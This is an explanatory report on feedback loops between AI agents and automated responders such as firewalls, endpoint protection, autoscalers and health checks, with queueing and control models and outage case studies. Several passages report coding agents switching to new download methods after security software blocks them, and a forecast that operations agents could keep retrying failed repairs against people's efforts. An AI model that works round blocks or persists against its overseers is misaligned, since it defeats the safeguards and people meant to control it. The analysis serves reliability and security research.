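# Feedback loops between AI agents and automated defensive systems

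## AI agents, automated responders and how they form a loop

An AI agent is a program built on a language model (software that generates text, including computer commands) that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in a computer system. Companies use AI agents to write code, install software and repair faults. The systems where these agents work already contain many automated responders, which are programs, such as firewalls and autoscalers, that detect a condition and act on it without a person. A feedback loop forms when an agent's action changes what a responder detects, and the responder's reaction changes what the agent does next. Such a loop can turn a harmless action into an outage even when every program works as designed.

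Engineers have decades of experience with loops that involve only automated responders, but loops that include an AI agent's decisions are much newer, and there is little evidence about them.

### What an AI agent does

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the model can operate through text, such as a command line, a web browser or the controls of a cloud service. A person or an alert supplies the goal, such as making a project's tests pass. The model writes a command, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the output, including any error message. The model then uses that output to write the next command. The loop continues until the model treats the goal as met, gives up or reaches a limit. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe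 the same cycle as planning, acting, reflecting and improving. They place AI systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4 and expect systems near the top to be harder to predict and audit.

Failed attempts are an ordinary part of the cycle. Willison calls coding agents "brute force tools" and recommends them for problems that take tedious trial and error. By default, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code need a person's approval for almost every command, but they also have a mode that approves everything, which lets an agent try again after a refusal without a person's review. Willison considers that mode dangerous but also the key to the most productive results.

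### What each responder detects, does and needs in order to reset

A firewall controls the traffic that passes between networks, or between one machine and the network it is connected to. It checks each connection against rules about addresses, the state of the connection or, in more advanced products, the content. The US standards institute NIST recommends in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (2009) that firewalls block whatever the rules do not expressly permit. These blocks do not expire on their own, and NIST advises organisations to change the rules through a formal process, so a program that repeats a forbidden connection is refused every time until the rule changes.

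Endpoint protection is security software that watches behaviour on a computer and can block, kill or quarantine programs. Quarantining a file, account or machine means isolating it automatically because it looks suspicious. The software's rules describe things that intruders tend to do. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), an analysis by the security company Sophos of its own product's records, gives examples such as decrypting the passwords saved in a browser and writing to the folder of programs that start with the machine. Some rules block the action and others only log it. A blocking rule leaves the machine in service and fires again whenever the pattern recurs.

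A rate limiter refuses requests above a set number per unit of time. GitHub, a site where developers store code, generally allows a program 5,000 requests an hour if it identifies its user and 60 if it does not, according to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*. Requests over the limit return an error, along with the time when the hourly count resets. GitHub also applies secondary limits, for example on simultaneous requests. It may change these without notice, and a program cannot check how close it is to them. A program that is refused should wait before trying again, and wait longer after each further refusal.

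An autoscaler adds or removes computing capacity as measured load changes. The one in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, checks the load every 15 seconds by default. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the calculation, in which the result rounds up to a whole number:

desired copies = current copies × (current load ÷ target load)

If ten copies of a program use 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the Kubernetes autoscaler increases the number of copies to fifteen. It ignores deviations of up to 10% from the target. It adds copies immediately, but when it removes them, it goes no lower than the highest number it has calculated over the past five minutes. This limit is meant to stop the number of copies from swinging up and down, which Kubernetes' engineers call thrashing or flapping.

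A health check is a small test that a load balancer, the program that distributes traffic among servers, regularly runs on each server. *Health checks for Network Load Balancer target groups*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a default interval of about 30 seconds. By default, two failures in a row take a server out of service and five successes in a row put it back. Failover is the automatic transfer of work away from a component that looks unhealthy. For example, if a whole zone of data centres has no healthy server left, AWS removes the zone's address from the internet's directory and traffic goes elsewhere. If every server in every zone fails at once, the load balancer "fails open" and sends traffic to all of them. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* explains that customers can also feed the results to an autoscaler, which then replaces the failing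 servers. The health check's output is then the autoscaler's input, and a loop can form without an AI agent.

A response playbook is a scripted sequence of security actions that runs when an alert fires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of isolating the source of an event from the network, and warns that playbooks that act against regular activity may badly disrupt services. Microsoft says that during an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, its Defender security software selected isolation 102 seconds after the first alert, and took another 26 seconds to cut the machine off from everything except Defender's management traffic. This isolation ends after a set time, or earlier if an operator releases the machine. Defender can also suspend a user's account, and Microsoft says a customer's security team can undo every automatic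 action.

The last responder, the ticketing bot, keeps records. When an alert arrives, it opens a ticket and assigns it to an owner. A ticket describes a fault or a request and has a priority. It closes when its owner marks it as resolved, even if the cause remains. The owner may now be an operations agent, an AI agent built to diagnose and repair faults in running systems. Microsoft's *Tutorial* for connecting its Azure SRE Agent to the ticketing system ServiceNow lists what the agent can then do with a ticket: acknowledge it, investigate it, change its priority and resolve it. An optional quick-start plan lets the agent handle high-priority tickets autonomously.

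### A hypothetical loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to set up a project on a Windows laptop. The project needs a newer version of Python, so the agent tries to download the installer from the official site with a built-in Windows utility. Intruders use the same utility to download malware, so the endpoint protection blocks the command. The agent reads the error and tries another built-in utility, but intruders use that one too, so the endpoint protection blocks it as well. Sophos recorded OpenAI's Codex agent doing this much, but the rest of the example is invented.

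The second attempt matches a different rule from the first. Two download techniques on one machine within minutes look more like the work of a person at a keyboard than a faulty installer, so the security software merges the alerts into one incident and raises its severity. A response playbook then isolates the laptop. A monitoring system detects that the laptop has stopped responding, and a ticketing bot opens a ticket for an operations agent. The operations agent checks the logs, finds a legitimate download address and no malware, lifts the isolation and closes the ticket.

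The coding agent stalled because the laptop could not reach the agent's language model, which runs in a remote data centre. Now the connection is back. The agent still has the same goal and the installer is still missing, so it tries a third method.

Nothing in this story malfunctions, and the operations agent is right about the facts. But it fixed only the fault on its ticket, a missing connection. It didn't address the conflict that caused the fault, which is that the task needs a download and the rules forbid the usual ways of getting one.

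The example requires several conditions to hold at once. Microsoft reserves automatic containment for detectors with a precision of at least 99% on production data. That allows up to about one mistaken action in a hundred, though it seems unclear whether the figure holds on machines where coding agents are busy. The company must also have given the operations agent the authority to release isolated machines, which many security teams would presumably refuse. A developer at the laptop might also tell the coding agent to stop.

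### Four outcomes

A loop that nobody interrupts can go wrong in different ways.

- Runaway growth: each trip round the loop enlarges the disturbance. An overloaded service refuses requests, its clients send every refused request again several times, and the repeats overload it further.
- Oscillation: the system swings between two states because corrections arrive too late or are too strong. The consultancy Cloudsoft describes an application whose servers failed their health checks whenever the database slowed down, so that the load balancer removed them, the database recovered for lack of traffic, the servers came back and the cycle began again.
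- Lockout: a responder shuts out a program, user or machine, and the reaction to being shut out keeps it there. GitHub may ban a program that goes on sending requests after the rate limiter has refused them.
- Cascade: a failure spreads from one component to others through their reactions to it. In the example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, one overloaded copy of a service fails, its load moves to the remaining copies, and they fail in turn.

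Google's engineers define a cascading failure as one that grows through positive feedback, a definition that also covers runaway growth. Distinguishing the two is still useful because a surge of repeated requests can stay inside one service, while a cascade by definition spreads beyond it. Oscillation can go unnoticed. In Cloudsoft's example, staff at the site had set their alarm to go off after 15 minutes of downtime, but each cycle was shorter than that, so the alarm never went off.

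The laptop could end up in any of these conditions. If each round is like the last, it oscillates between isolation and release. If the security software responds more severely to each new method, and also suspends the developer's account, the disturbance grows. If the coding agent's new attempts trigger isolation again each time it lapses, the result is a lockout. If other jobs run under the suspended account and stop with it, the result is a cascade. The outcome depends largely on how strong each reaction is and how late it comes, the two central quantities in control theory.

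### Three roles for an agent

The coding agent in the example triggers a defence because its work resembles an attack, and a responder then acts against the agent. Sophos found that some rules which used to fire almost exclusively on malicious activity now fire on benign agents.

The operations agent is one of several responders. Like an autoscaler, it detects a condition and acts on it, but it can choose from far more actions. In what Microsoft calls reader mode, its operations agent only recommends a repair and a person carries it out, while in autonomous mode the agent can take corrective action itself. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, likens putting agents on call to adding automation to a control system. He expects the agents to succeed in many cases, but worries that in a complex incident their failed repairs could make matters worse before anyone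 calls a person, and that people would then have to fight agents that keep trying. This is a forecast, and he reports no such case.

An agent can also add load without doing anything suspicious or repairing anything. GitHub counts the requests that different applications make for one user against a shared budget. If an application with an allowance of 15,000 requests an hour makes 10,000 of them, the user's personal access tokens, whose allowance is 5,000, have none left. An agent that uses up the budget this way could cause a developer's other tools to fail, and the systems monitoring those tools would then react to a fault that lies elsewhere. These roles can overlap, as when an operations agent sends heavy queries to a database that is already under strain.

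### What separates an agent from a script

Automated systems have run scripts, or fixed lists of commands, against one another for decades. An agent differs from a script partly in that it tries another method when a responder blocks the first. A script that repeats a blocked download triggers the same rule every time, and an analyst can recognise the pattern and silence the alert. An agent that tries several techniques may trigger several rules, and security software that correlates alerts treats that variety as a sign of an intruder. According to Sophos, switching methods after a block used to distinguish an active adversary from a "dumb script", but benign agents now do it routinely.

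An agent can also read a responder's output and act on it. If a refusal includes a wait time, the agent can wait that long. If the agent is told that a company policy forbids the action, it may stop and ask, or it may look for a method that the policy does not mention.

Agents differ from scripts partly in degree, since scripts can also include fallback methods and waiting times. But an engineer can read a script beforehand and list every branch, which isn't possible for an agent because its next step depends on the text it has just received.

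### Kinds of evidence

Control theory and load models can show which conditions make a loop unstable, but using them requires the size and delay of each reaction, which are much easier to get for an autoscaler than for an agent. Outage reports can trace a whole loop through a real system minute by minute, but companies choose what to publish, and most of the well-documented cases involve only older automation. Security records can show that defences react to agents and what the agents try next, but Sophos' records cover seven days of one company's product, and Sophos calls them a first pass. Ticketing records can show how much work automated systems create for one another, but they seldom show why.

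Product documentation establishes what a responder or an agent can do, so it can show that a loop is possible but not how often one occurs. Experiments come closest to establishing cause and effect, because a researcher can run the same fault with and without the agent. However, the test systems are much smaller than a company's and often include only some of the responders an agent would encounter there.

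## What control theory and load models predict

Control theory is the engineering study of systems that measure an error and act to reduce it, as a thermostat does. Load models, based on the mathematics of queues, describe services that receive requests faster than they can answer them. Both are much older than AI agents and explain how parts that work correctly alone can fail together.

The central quantity is loop gain, the size of the reaction the loop sends back for each unit of disturbance. A disturbance shrinks with each trip round the loop if the gain is low, and grows if the gain is too high. Three small models show how high the gain can be before disturbances grow. They use round numbers for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real system.

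### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a service has 10 servers too few. A responder measures the gap between capacity and demand and adds servers in proportion to it. Its measurement is one step old, because load figures take time to collect. If e(t) is the gap at step t, and K is the share of the measured gap that the responder corrects in one step, then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − K × e(t−1)

A negative gap means the service has too many servers. With K = 0.6, the first correction adds 6 servers and leaves a gap of 4. The responder then works from the old reading of 10, adds another 6 and overshoots. The number of servers swings above and below the target a few times, by less each time, and then settles.

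If a second responder with the same K, such as an operations agent, also adds servers when the service is short of them, both act on the same old reading, so their corrections add up to K = 1.2.

| Step | One responder (K = 0.6) | Two responders (K = 1.2) | Two responders, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −14 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −4.4 | −11.6 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −3.2 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
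| 5 | −0.56 | 19.1 | 0.00 |

After five steps, the two responders have turned a shortage of 10 into a shortage of 19, and the swings keep growing. Either responder alone would have closed the gap, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

The loop settles only if K lies between 0 and 1. If the gap multiplies by a factor r at each step, the equation becomes r² − r + K = 0. When K is above 0.25, the solutions are complex, so the gap swings between positive and negative, and the size of the swings multiplies by √K at each step. That factor is about 0.77 for K = 0.6, so the swings shrink, and about 1.10 for K = 1.2, so they grow. At K = 1 they continue at the same size. When K is between 0 and 0.25, the gap closes without overshooting.

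The delay matters as much as the gain. With fresh readings, any K below 2 is safe, and the same two responders settle almost at once (last column of the table). The limit on K falls to 1 when readings are one step old, about 0.62 at two steps, and about 0.45 at three. The single responder with K = 0.6 would therefore fail on its own if its readings were three steps old.

This model assumes that demand stays constant, that both responders have the same delay and that neither accounts for corrections already under way. It also sets no limit on the number of servers. Real systems have limits, so the service would probably swing between its minimum and maximum server counts rather than diverge forever. An operations agent might also read the autoscaler's log, find that new servers are already starting and do nothing, in which case the two responders' gains would not add together.

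The Kubernetes autoscaler's formula is designed to correct the whole measured gap at once, which corresponds to K = 1. Without its five-minute limit on removing copies, a lag of one full check in its load figures would put the autoscaler on the border between stability and instability.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real oscillation in which delay played a similar part. It happened in a data centre of a large commercial gaming platform and involved no AI agents. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it regular heartbeat signals to show that it was running. When some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that their heartbeats stopped arriving on time. The manager treated them as crashed too, put them to sleep and woke idle servers to replace them.

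Servers went to sleep almost immediately but took longer to wake, so the number of active servers fell before it rose, and the remaining servers became even busier. By the time the replacements were awake, the old servers were asleep and the replacements were overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered. The cause was not apparent from the code of the servers or the manager. The researchers reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 40 servers and proved that the system would settle if the manager delayed the sleep commands until the replacements were awake.

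### Alerts that lead to more alerts

The coding agent on the laptop met each block with a new method, which could raise an alert of its own. Suppose that each alert leads the agent to make m new attempts, and that each attempt raises an alert with probability q. One alert then leads to mq further alerts on average, those lead to (mq)² more, and so on. While mq is below 1, the expected total, including the first alert, is:

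1 + mq + (mq)² + … = 1/(1 − mq)

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, with the number of people whom each patient infects in place of mq.

If an agent makes five attempts after each alert and one attempt in ten raises an alert, mq is 0.5 and the expected total is 2 alerts. If one attempt in four raises an alert, mq is 1.25 and the expected total grows without limit. The tenth round would add about 9 alerts, for a total of about 43 by then. New detection rules could raise q from 0.1 to 0.25 without any change in the agent.

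The total also rises steeply just below the border, from 4 at q = 0.15 to 20 at q = 0.19. A company could therefore tighten its rules several times with little effect and then overwhelm its analysts with one more small change.

Above the border, a chain can still die out by chance. With m = 5 and q = 0.25, there is about a 24% chance that none of the five attempts triggers a response, which ends the chain immediately. Including chains that end later, about 55% die out on their own. A test of such an agent would therefore look harmless more often than not, and three tests in a row would all look harmless about one time in six.

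The model assumes that m and q stay constant and that attempts are independent. It also leaves out human intervention. A person who stops the agent after the third alert ends the chain regardless of the value of mq, so the model applies only until someone intervenes.

Alerts can also keep increasing when several kinds trigger one another, even if each kind would die out alone. Suppose a security alert leads on average to 0.5 more security alerts and 0.6 alerts from the monitoring system, and a monitoring alert leads to 0.5 more monitoring alerts and 0.6 security alerts. Each alert then leads to an average of 1.1 others, so the total grows.

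In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find the same effect in simulated fleets of AI agents. In their model, a compromised agent can affect others through technical links, such as shared credentials, or by persuading them through messages. They set the technical links so that each affected agent affected 0.8 others on average, which kept outbreaks small. When they added messages, through which each affected agent affected another 0.4 on average, the total rose to 1.2 and an outbreak reached 31% of a fleet of 4,000 agents. An operator who checked only the technical links would have measured 0.8 and missed the risk of a large outbreak.

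Their work also covers agents that respond to the average behaviour of the fleet. If λ is the strength of that response, any shock to the whole fleet grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.6 the formula gives 2.5, and their simulation gave 2.49. In another simulation, they assumed that λ was 0.1 normally and 0.6 under stress. The agents then tended to do badly at the same time, even though they shared no model, prompt or tool.

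Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative. Their model has no firewalls or autoscalers, and its agents affect only one another. It supports the point that two channels can each be acceptable alone and unacceptable together, but it does not show that any existing fleet is near the border.

### Retries and metastable failure

When a request fails, the program that sent it usually tries again. This works well for brief faults, but the attempts multiply when programs call one another in layers. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, the web server calls an accounts program, and the accounts program calls a database. Each of the three callers tries up to four times. If the database doesn't respond, one tap on the phone leads to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database requests.

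Retries multiply the load most when the database is already failing. If each request to the database fails independently with probability p, and the callers retry until the first success or the 64th failure, they send an average of (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p) requests. That is 2 requests when half fail, about 10 when 90% fail and 64 when all fail. An AI agent that tries a failing command up to four times adds another layer of retries, which raises the maximum from 64 to 256.

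*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger, such as a surge of traffic or the loss of some servers, has ended. The trigger starts a sustaining effect, such as retries, that adds enough work to keep the service overloaded. The overload then causes more retries, which prolong the overload, so removing the trigger doesn't restore service.

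*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one server answers 10 requests a second on average and its clients send 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds tries again, up to three times. For 200 seconds the clients send 20 requests a second, and the queue fills. The load then returns to 9.5 requests a second, which the server had handled without trouble before, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later.

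With about 100 requests in the queue, a new request waits about 10 seconds, which is longer than the client's 9-second limit, so the client sends it again. In the worst case, every request arrives four times, and 9.5 requests a second become 38. The server is fully busy, but it spends almost all of its time on old copies whose answers arrive too late to be useful.

Reducing the load to 8 requests a second let the simulated system recover quickly, partly because it raised spare capacity from half a request a second to two. Even if nobody retried, that would cut the time to drain a queue of 100 requests from 200 seconds to 50.

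Without retries, the same server would always recover once the load fell below its capacity, and the recovery time would be proportional to the length of the queue. With retries, the expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue has room for about 75 requests. A longer queue, which an engineer might add as a safety margin, can therefore make an outage last longer.

Bronson and colleagues regard the root cause as "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger", because many different triggers can lead to the same state. Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about large distributed systems, quotes this conclusion with approval. If an investigation stops at the surge of traffic, the loop will still be there when the next surge comes.

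### Why a loop is necessary but not enough

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove what metastable failures have in common. They describe each part of a system by its distance from a good state. For a server, this distance could be how many more requests are waiting than it can answer in one step. A part is stabilising if its own actions never increase its distance and it reaches the good state whenever its surroundings behave well enough.

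Their theorem applies to systems of stabilising parts that can settle together. If such a system has a metastable failure, it must contain a cycle in which each part can push the next out of its good state or keep it out. In the retry example, the client's repeated requests fill the server's queue. The server then spends its capacity on old copies and leaves the client's newer requests unanswered.

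But a system can contain such a cycle and still recover. In one simulation, a server can answer 35 requests per step, and its clients send 30 new ones per step and repeat each unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers from a mild surge but not from a more severe one. If the server answers new requests before repeats, the system recovers from both, although the cycle is still there. Recovery therefore depends on the order in which the parts act. Having clients wait longer after each failed attempt also ends the failure but adds some delay.

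The theorem lets engineers rule out this kind of failure by checking, for each pair of parts, whether either can disturb the other, and then looking for a cycle. This is practical for a firewall or an autoscaler, but not for an AI agent, because nobody can list all the actions it might take.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem assumes a part never moves itself further from its good state. An operations agent violates this assumption when it applies a wrong repair. Farahbakhsh and colleagues advise designers to split such a part into smaller ones that meet the assumption, but it is hard to see how anyone would split a language model's decisions that way. The theorem therefore applies more safely to the responders around an agent than to the agent itself.

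### AI agents in a shared environment

Research on risks from groups of AI agents uses many of the same ideas. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among the main risks and proposes treating a group of agents as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. These quantities include the agents' actions and the state of their environment. If the agents learn, their strategies also change, which gives the system more ways to become unstable.

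The best-known example of feedback between automated systems is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading programs, none of them AI agents in the present sense, reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Later studies concluded that these programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that if many agents receive the same signal and follow similar strategies, they may all act at once, and that the risk could grow if a few language models make the decisions for many agents. In the model of delayed correction, the gains of such agents add up. Ten agents that each correct 15% of a gap are harmless individually, but their combined gain is K = 1.5.

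Hammond and colleagues also report that a standard machine-learning method that reliably finds the best strategy for one agent can keep cycling through strategies when several agents with partly conflicting goals use it. In some mathematical settings, chaotic behaviour, which is extremely sensitive to small initial differences, becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. They knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems of the time, and they say that most of the research uses small, abstract games and simple learning programs. These results seem a weak guide to coding agents, which usually don't retrain themselves while they work.

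Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls such indirect links "substrate coupling". The substrate is the medium the agents share, such as a file system, a network or a marketplace. Two agents are coupled if one changes something in the substrate that affects the other, or if one agent's output becomes the other's input, even if neither has any information about the other's existence.

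In one example, a team of agents shares a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent uses credits whenever they help with its own task, so the pool runs out well before the reset and every agent stalls, including those that used little. In another example, a seller cuts its price slightly and a large number of shopping agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the demand, the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. This closely resembles delayed correction with too high a gain, because each agent reacts to a price that the others are about to change.

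Reid and colleagues analyze only interactions between AI agents, including substrate coupling, in which agents affect each other through a shared environment. For example, a coding agent and an operations agent that never communicate could still affect each other through the state of one machine. Extending this idea to automated responders is a fairly direct inference, because responders also change the shared environment when they add a firewall rule, suspend an account or isolate a laptop. Reid and colleagues give examples of such links and terms for describing them, but do not measure how strong they are.

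### When protection makes a cascade worse

Most of this research concerns agents that pursue tasks or trade. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, consider protective systems. Their survey, *SoK*, covers AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. One of the fifty questions that guided their reading was "When and how do protective AI systems inadvertently worsen cascades?"

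A review of 226 sources describes two ways that protective systems may cause problems. An attacker may learn which inputs make a system react and use its reaction to do harm. Several systems in the same place may also reinforce a disturbance rather than dampen it, because each reacts to the others. The review describes this second mechanism only briefly and does not measure it. Only 23 of the sources dealt with failures that spread between systems, and the review calls the evidence sparse.

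The models suggest three more specific conditions under which protection can make matters worse. The protective system may remove capacity from a system already short of it, as the cluster manager did when it put busy servers to sleep. Several responders may correct the same fault using the same outdated reading. Blocking a harmless program may lead to more than one new alert on average. None of these conditions requires an attacker or AI in the protective system.

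The models don't show whether automated defenses do more harm than good. A responder that occasionally enlarges an outage may also stop many intrusions, so a company would have to compare the two effects. Raising the threshold at which the responder reacts would lower the loop gain but could let more real attacks through.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

For real agents, the gain, the delay and the probability of raising an alert are mostly unknown. Nagaraj and Lee call fitting their model to data from real deployments the central open problem. Without such data, the models can show that a loop could become unstable, but not whether a particular company's loop is close to instability.

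A rough estimate of q, the probability that an attempt triggers another alert, may not be enough to predict whether alerts will die out. If an agent makes five attempts after each alert, the expected total is 20 alerts at q = 0.19 but grows without limit at q = 0.21. An engineer would have to observe about 1,600 attempts to reduce the standard error of q to 0.01, which would still barely distinguish the two cases.

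The quantities are also unlikely to stay constant. An agent that reads a clear refusal may stop, which makes m zero. An agent that continues will probably try ordinary methods first, so its later attempts may look more and more like an attack. Suppose m is 5 and q rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four rounds. The first alert leads on average to 0.5 alerts in the next round, followed by 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5. The number of alerts falls at first and later rises, so a short test would miss the rise. A new version of the language model or a differently worded error message could change the quantities again.

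Models also leave out links that nobody has thought of. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which a data centre's air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A temperature-control program put the server to sleep, but the load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it overheated. The loop ran through the server's temperature, which designers of load balancers rarely model.

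Even for ordinary servers, Alvaro and colleagues found that a simplified model can differ significantly from a detailed simulation. In their example, they had to raise the simplified model's timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds before the two agreed. They still consider such models indispensable for deciding what to test, since a single load test can take a day or more to set up. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, recommend combining simple models with detailed simulations and with emulators, which are programs that imitate the real service. For a server, this approach has reduced the time to reproduce a failure from weeks to hours. For an AI agent, the detailed simulation would have to run the agent itself many times against the responders it will meet.

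## Outages caused by interacting automation without AI agents

In four recent outages at large internet companies, one automated system deleted, spread or amplified what another had produced. None of the companies attributes its outage to an AI agent, so the cases are evidence about the automated responders an agent would work among, not about agents. Not all four outages involved a feedback loop in the strict sense.

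### AWS, October 2025

Programs find an online service through DNS, which translates the service's name into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS services such as the database DynamoDB have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates as machines join or fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes this software. A planner lists the load balancers that should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three workers, each in a different zone of data centres, independently write these lists into DNS so that updates continue if one worker fails.

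Before a worker starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. On the night of October 19, 2025, one worker was unusually delayed and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the planner produced many newer plans, and a faster worker applied one of them everywhere. By the time the slow worker reached DynamoDB's main address for the Northern Virginia region, its check was out of date, and it overwrote the new plan with its old one. At the same time, the fast worker began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. It deleted the plan the slow worker had just put into use, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region from the directory.

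The deletion also left the records in a state that no worker could update, so people had to repair them by hand. Engineers identified the DNS problem 50 minutes into the outage and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. AWS calls the cause a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. This was a single collision, but feedback loops followed during the recovery, which took almost 12 more hours.

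EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that holds a lease on each physical machine and checks the machine every few minutes. These checks require DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the database outage. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished. The failed attempts added more work to the queue, so retries sustained the overload, making this a metastable failure. EC2 could not launch new servers normally, and AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. the manager had leases on all the physical machines.

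Health checks and failover then formed a loop of their own. New virtual servers were starting again, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The health-check system brought some of these servers into service before the settings arrived, so checks failed even where the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system kept removing healthy capacity from DNS when a check failed and restoring it when a later check succeeded. This switching increased the health-check system's load until its checks ran late, and the delays triggered automatic failover away from whole zones. Some applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic.

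AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers ended the loop by switching off automatic failover, a safety mechanism. This let all the healthy equipment back into service, and the connection errors stopped. The engineers switched failover on again at 2:09 p.m.

Two other services had problems because automation took machines out of use while replacements were hard to get. Lambda runs customers' code on demand, and some of its servers were terminated after failing health checks while EC2 still had trouble launching new ones. In Redshift, a data-analysis service, software tries to replace a machine whose credentials have expired. The replacements could not start, so the affected databases got stuck partway through the process. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, almost 14 hours after the official end of the outage. The gaming platform's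 cluster manager, which put busy servers to sleep too early, had a similar flaw.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lost access to their mailboxes. Users connect to the service through gateway servers that other Microsoft services can also use. Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateways' configuration.

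A July update introduced the defect. Under heavy load, tasks inside a Windows process had to wait for one another until the server ran out of processor time and memory. The update had passed its load tests, but *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and that the defect was worse on machines with more cores. The newest gateways were therefore probably the most vulnerable.

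EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reports that nearly 14% of the capacity of the gateway that Exchange Online uses was out of service on November 12, and that traffic from the video-meeting service Teams had moved to that gateway about 15 hours before the outage began. These conditions coincided with peak North American traffic. Losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the usual traffic on each of the others, which Microsoft considered well within their limits.

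When the first servers stopped responding, the traffic management software sent their traffic to the servers that still worked, as designed, and the extra load triggered the same defect there. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. If the traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have had more than five times its usual load.

Restarting servers did not help at first, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Microsoft's automated recovery could not handle such a broad failure, and its usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a status message in which Microsoft conceded that its actions had "not provided the anticipated relief". Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier Windows code and applied it to one group of servers after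 another. That took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) reports that the impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC the next day, nearly 24 hours.

This was the kind of cascade that Google's engineers describe. Microsoft attributes the outage to the defect and says the gateways would have coped with the three conditions without it. Bronson and colleagues look for the loop that sustains an outage rather than its trigger, so they would presumably attribute it to the redistribution of traffic. The two views lead to different repairs. Removing the defect prevents a repeat of this outage, but another fault that makes servers fail under load could spread in the same way unless the software also limits how much traffic it moves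 or rejects some of it.

The outage also affected Microsoft's Defender security software and Intune, which companies use to manage their devices. Some customers may therefore have lost part of their automated defences along with their email.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. The model only produces a score, so it is not an AI agent. It uses a file listing the features it should consider, such as traits of a request. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it to its whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots. The file normally listed about 60 features. The software that routes traffic accepted at most 200 because it reserved memory for them in advance.

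On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database (Cloudflare, 2025). A query that ran every five minutes to generate a file for the network's routing software then began to return duplicate rows. The duplicates made the file larger than the software allowed, and the software crashed when it loaded the file. Because the engineers were introducing the change gradually, the query returned duplicates only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change. Each new file could therefore be good or bad, and the network failed and recovered repeatedly until every part of the database had the change, after which it stayed down.

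An internal error seldom goes away and comes back, so Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The company had recently seen a series of very large ones. Its status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, also happened to go down, and some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both. An automated test had detected the errors at 11:31 UTC, within minutes of the first failures, but engineers spent the next hour and a half investigating a storage service that depended on the failing software and trying measures such as limiting accounts. They did not focus on the file until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an old, correct one and most traffic was flowing again. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

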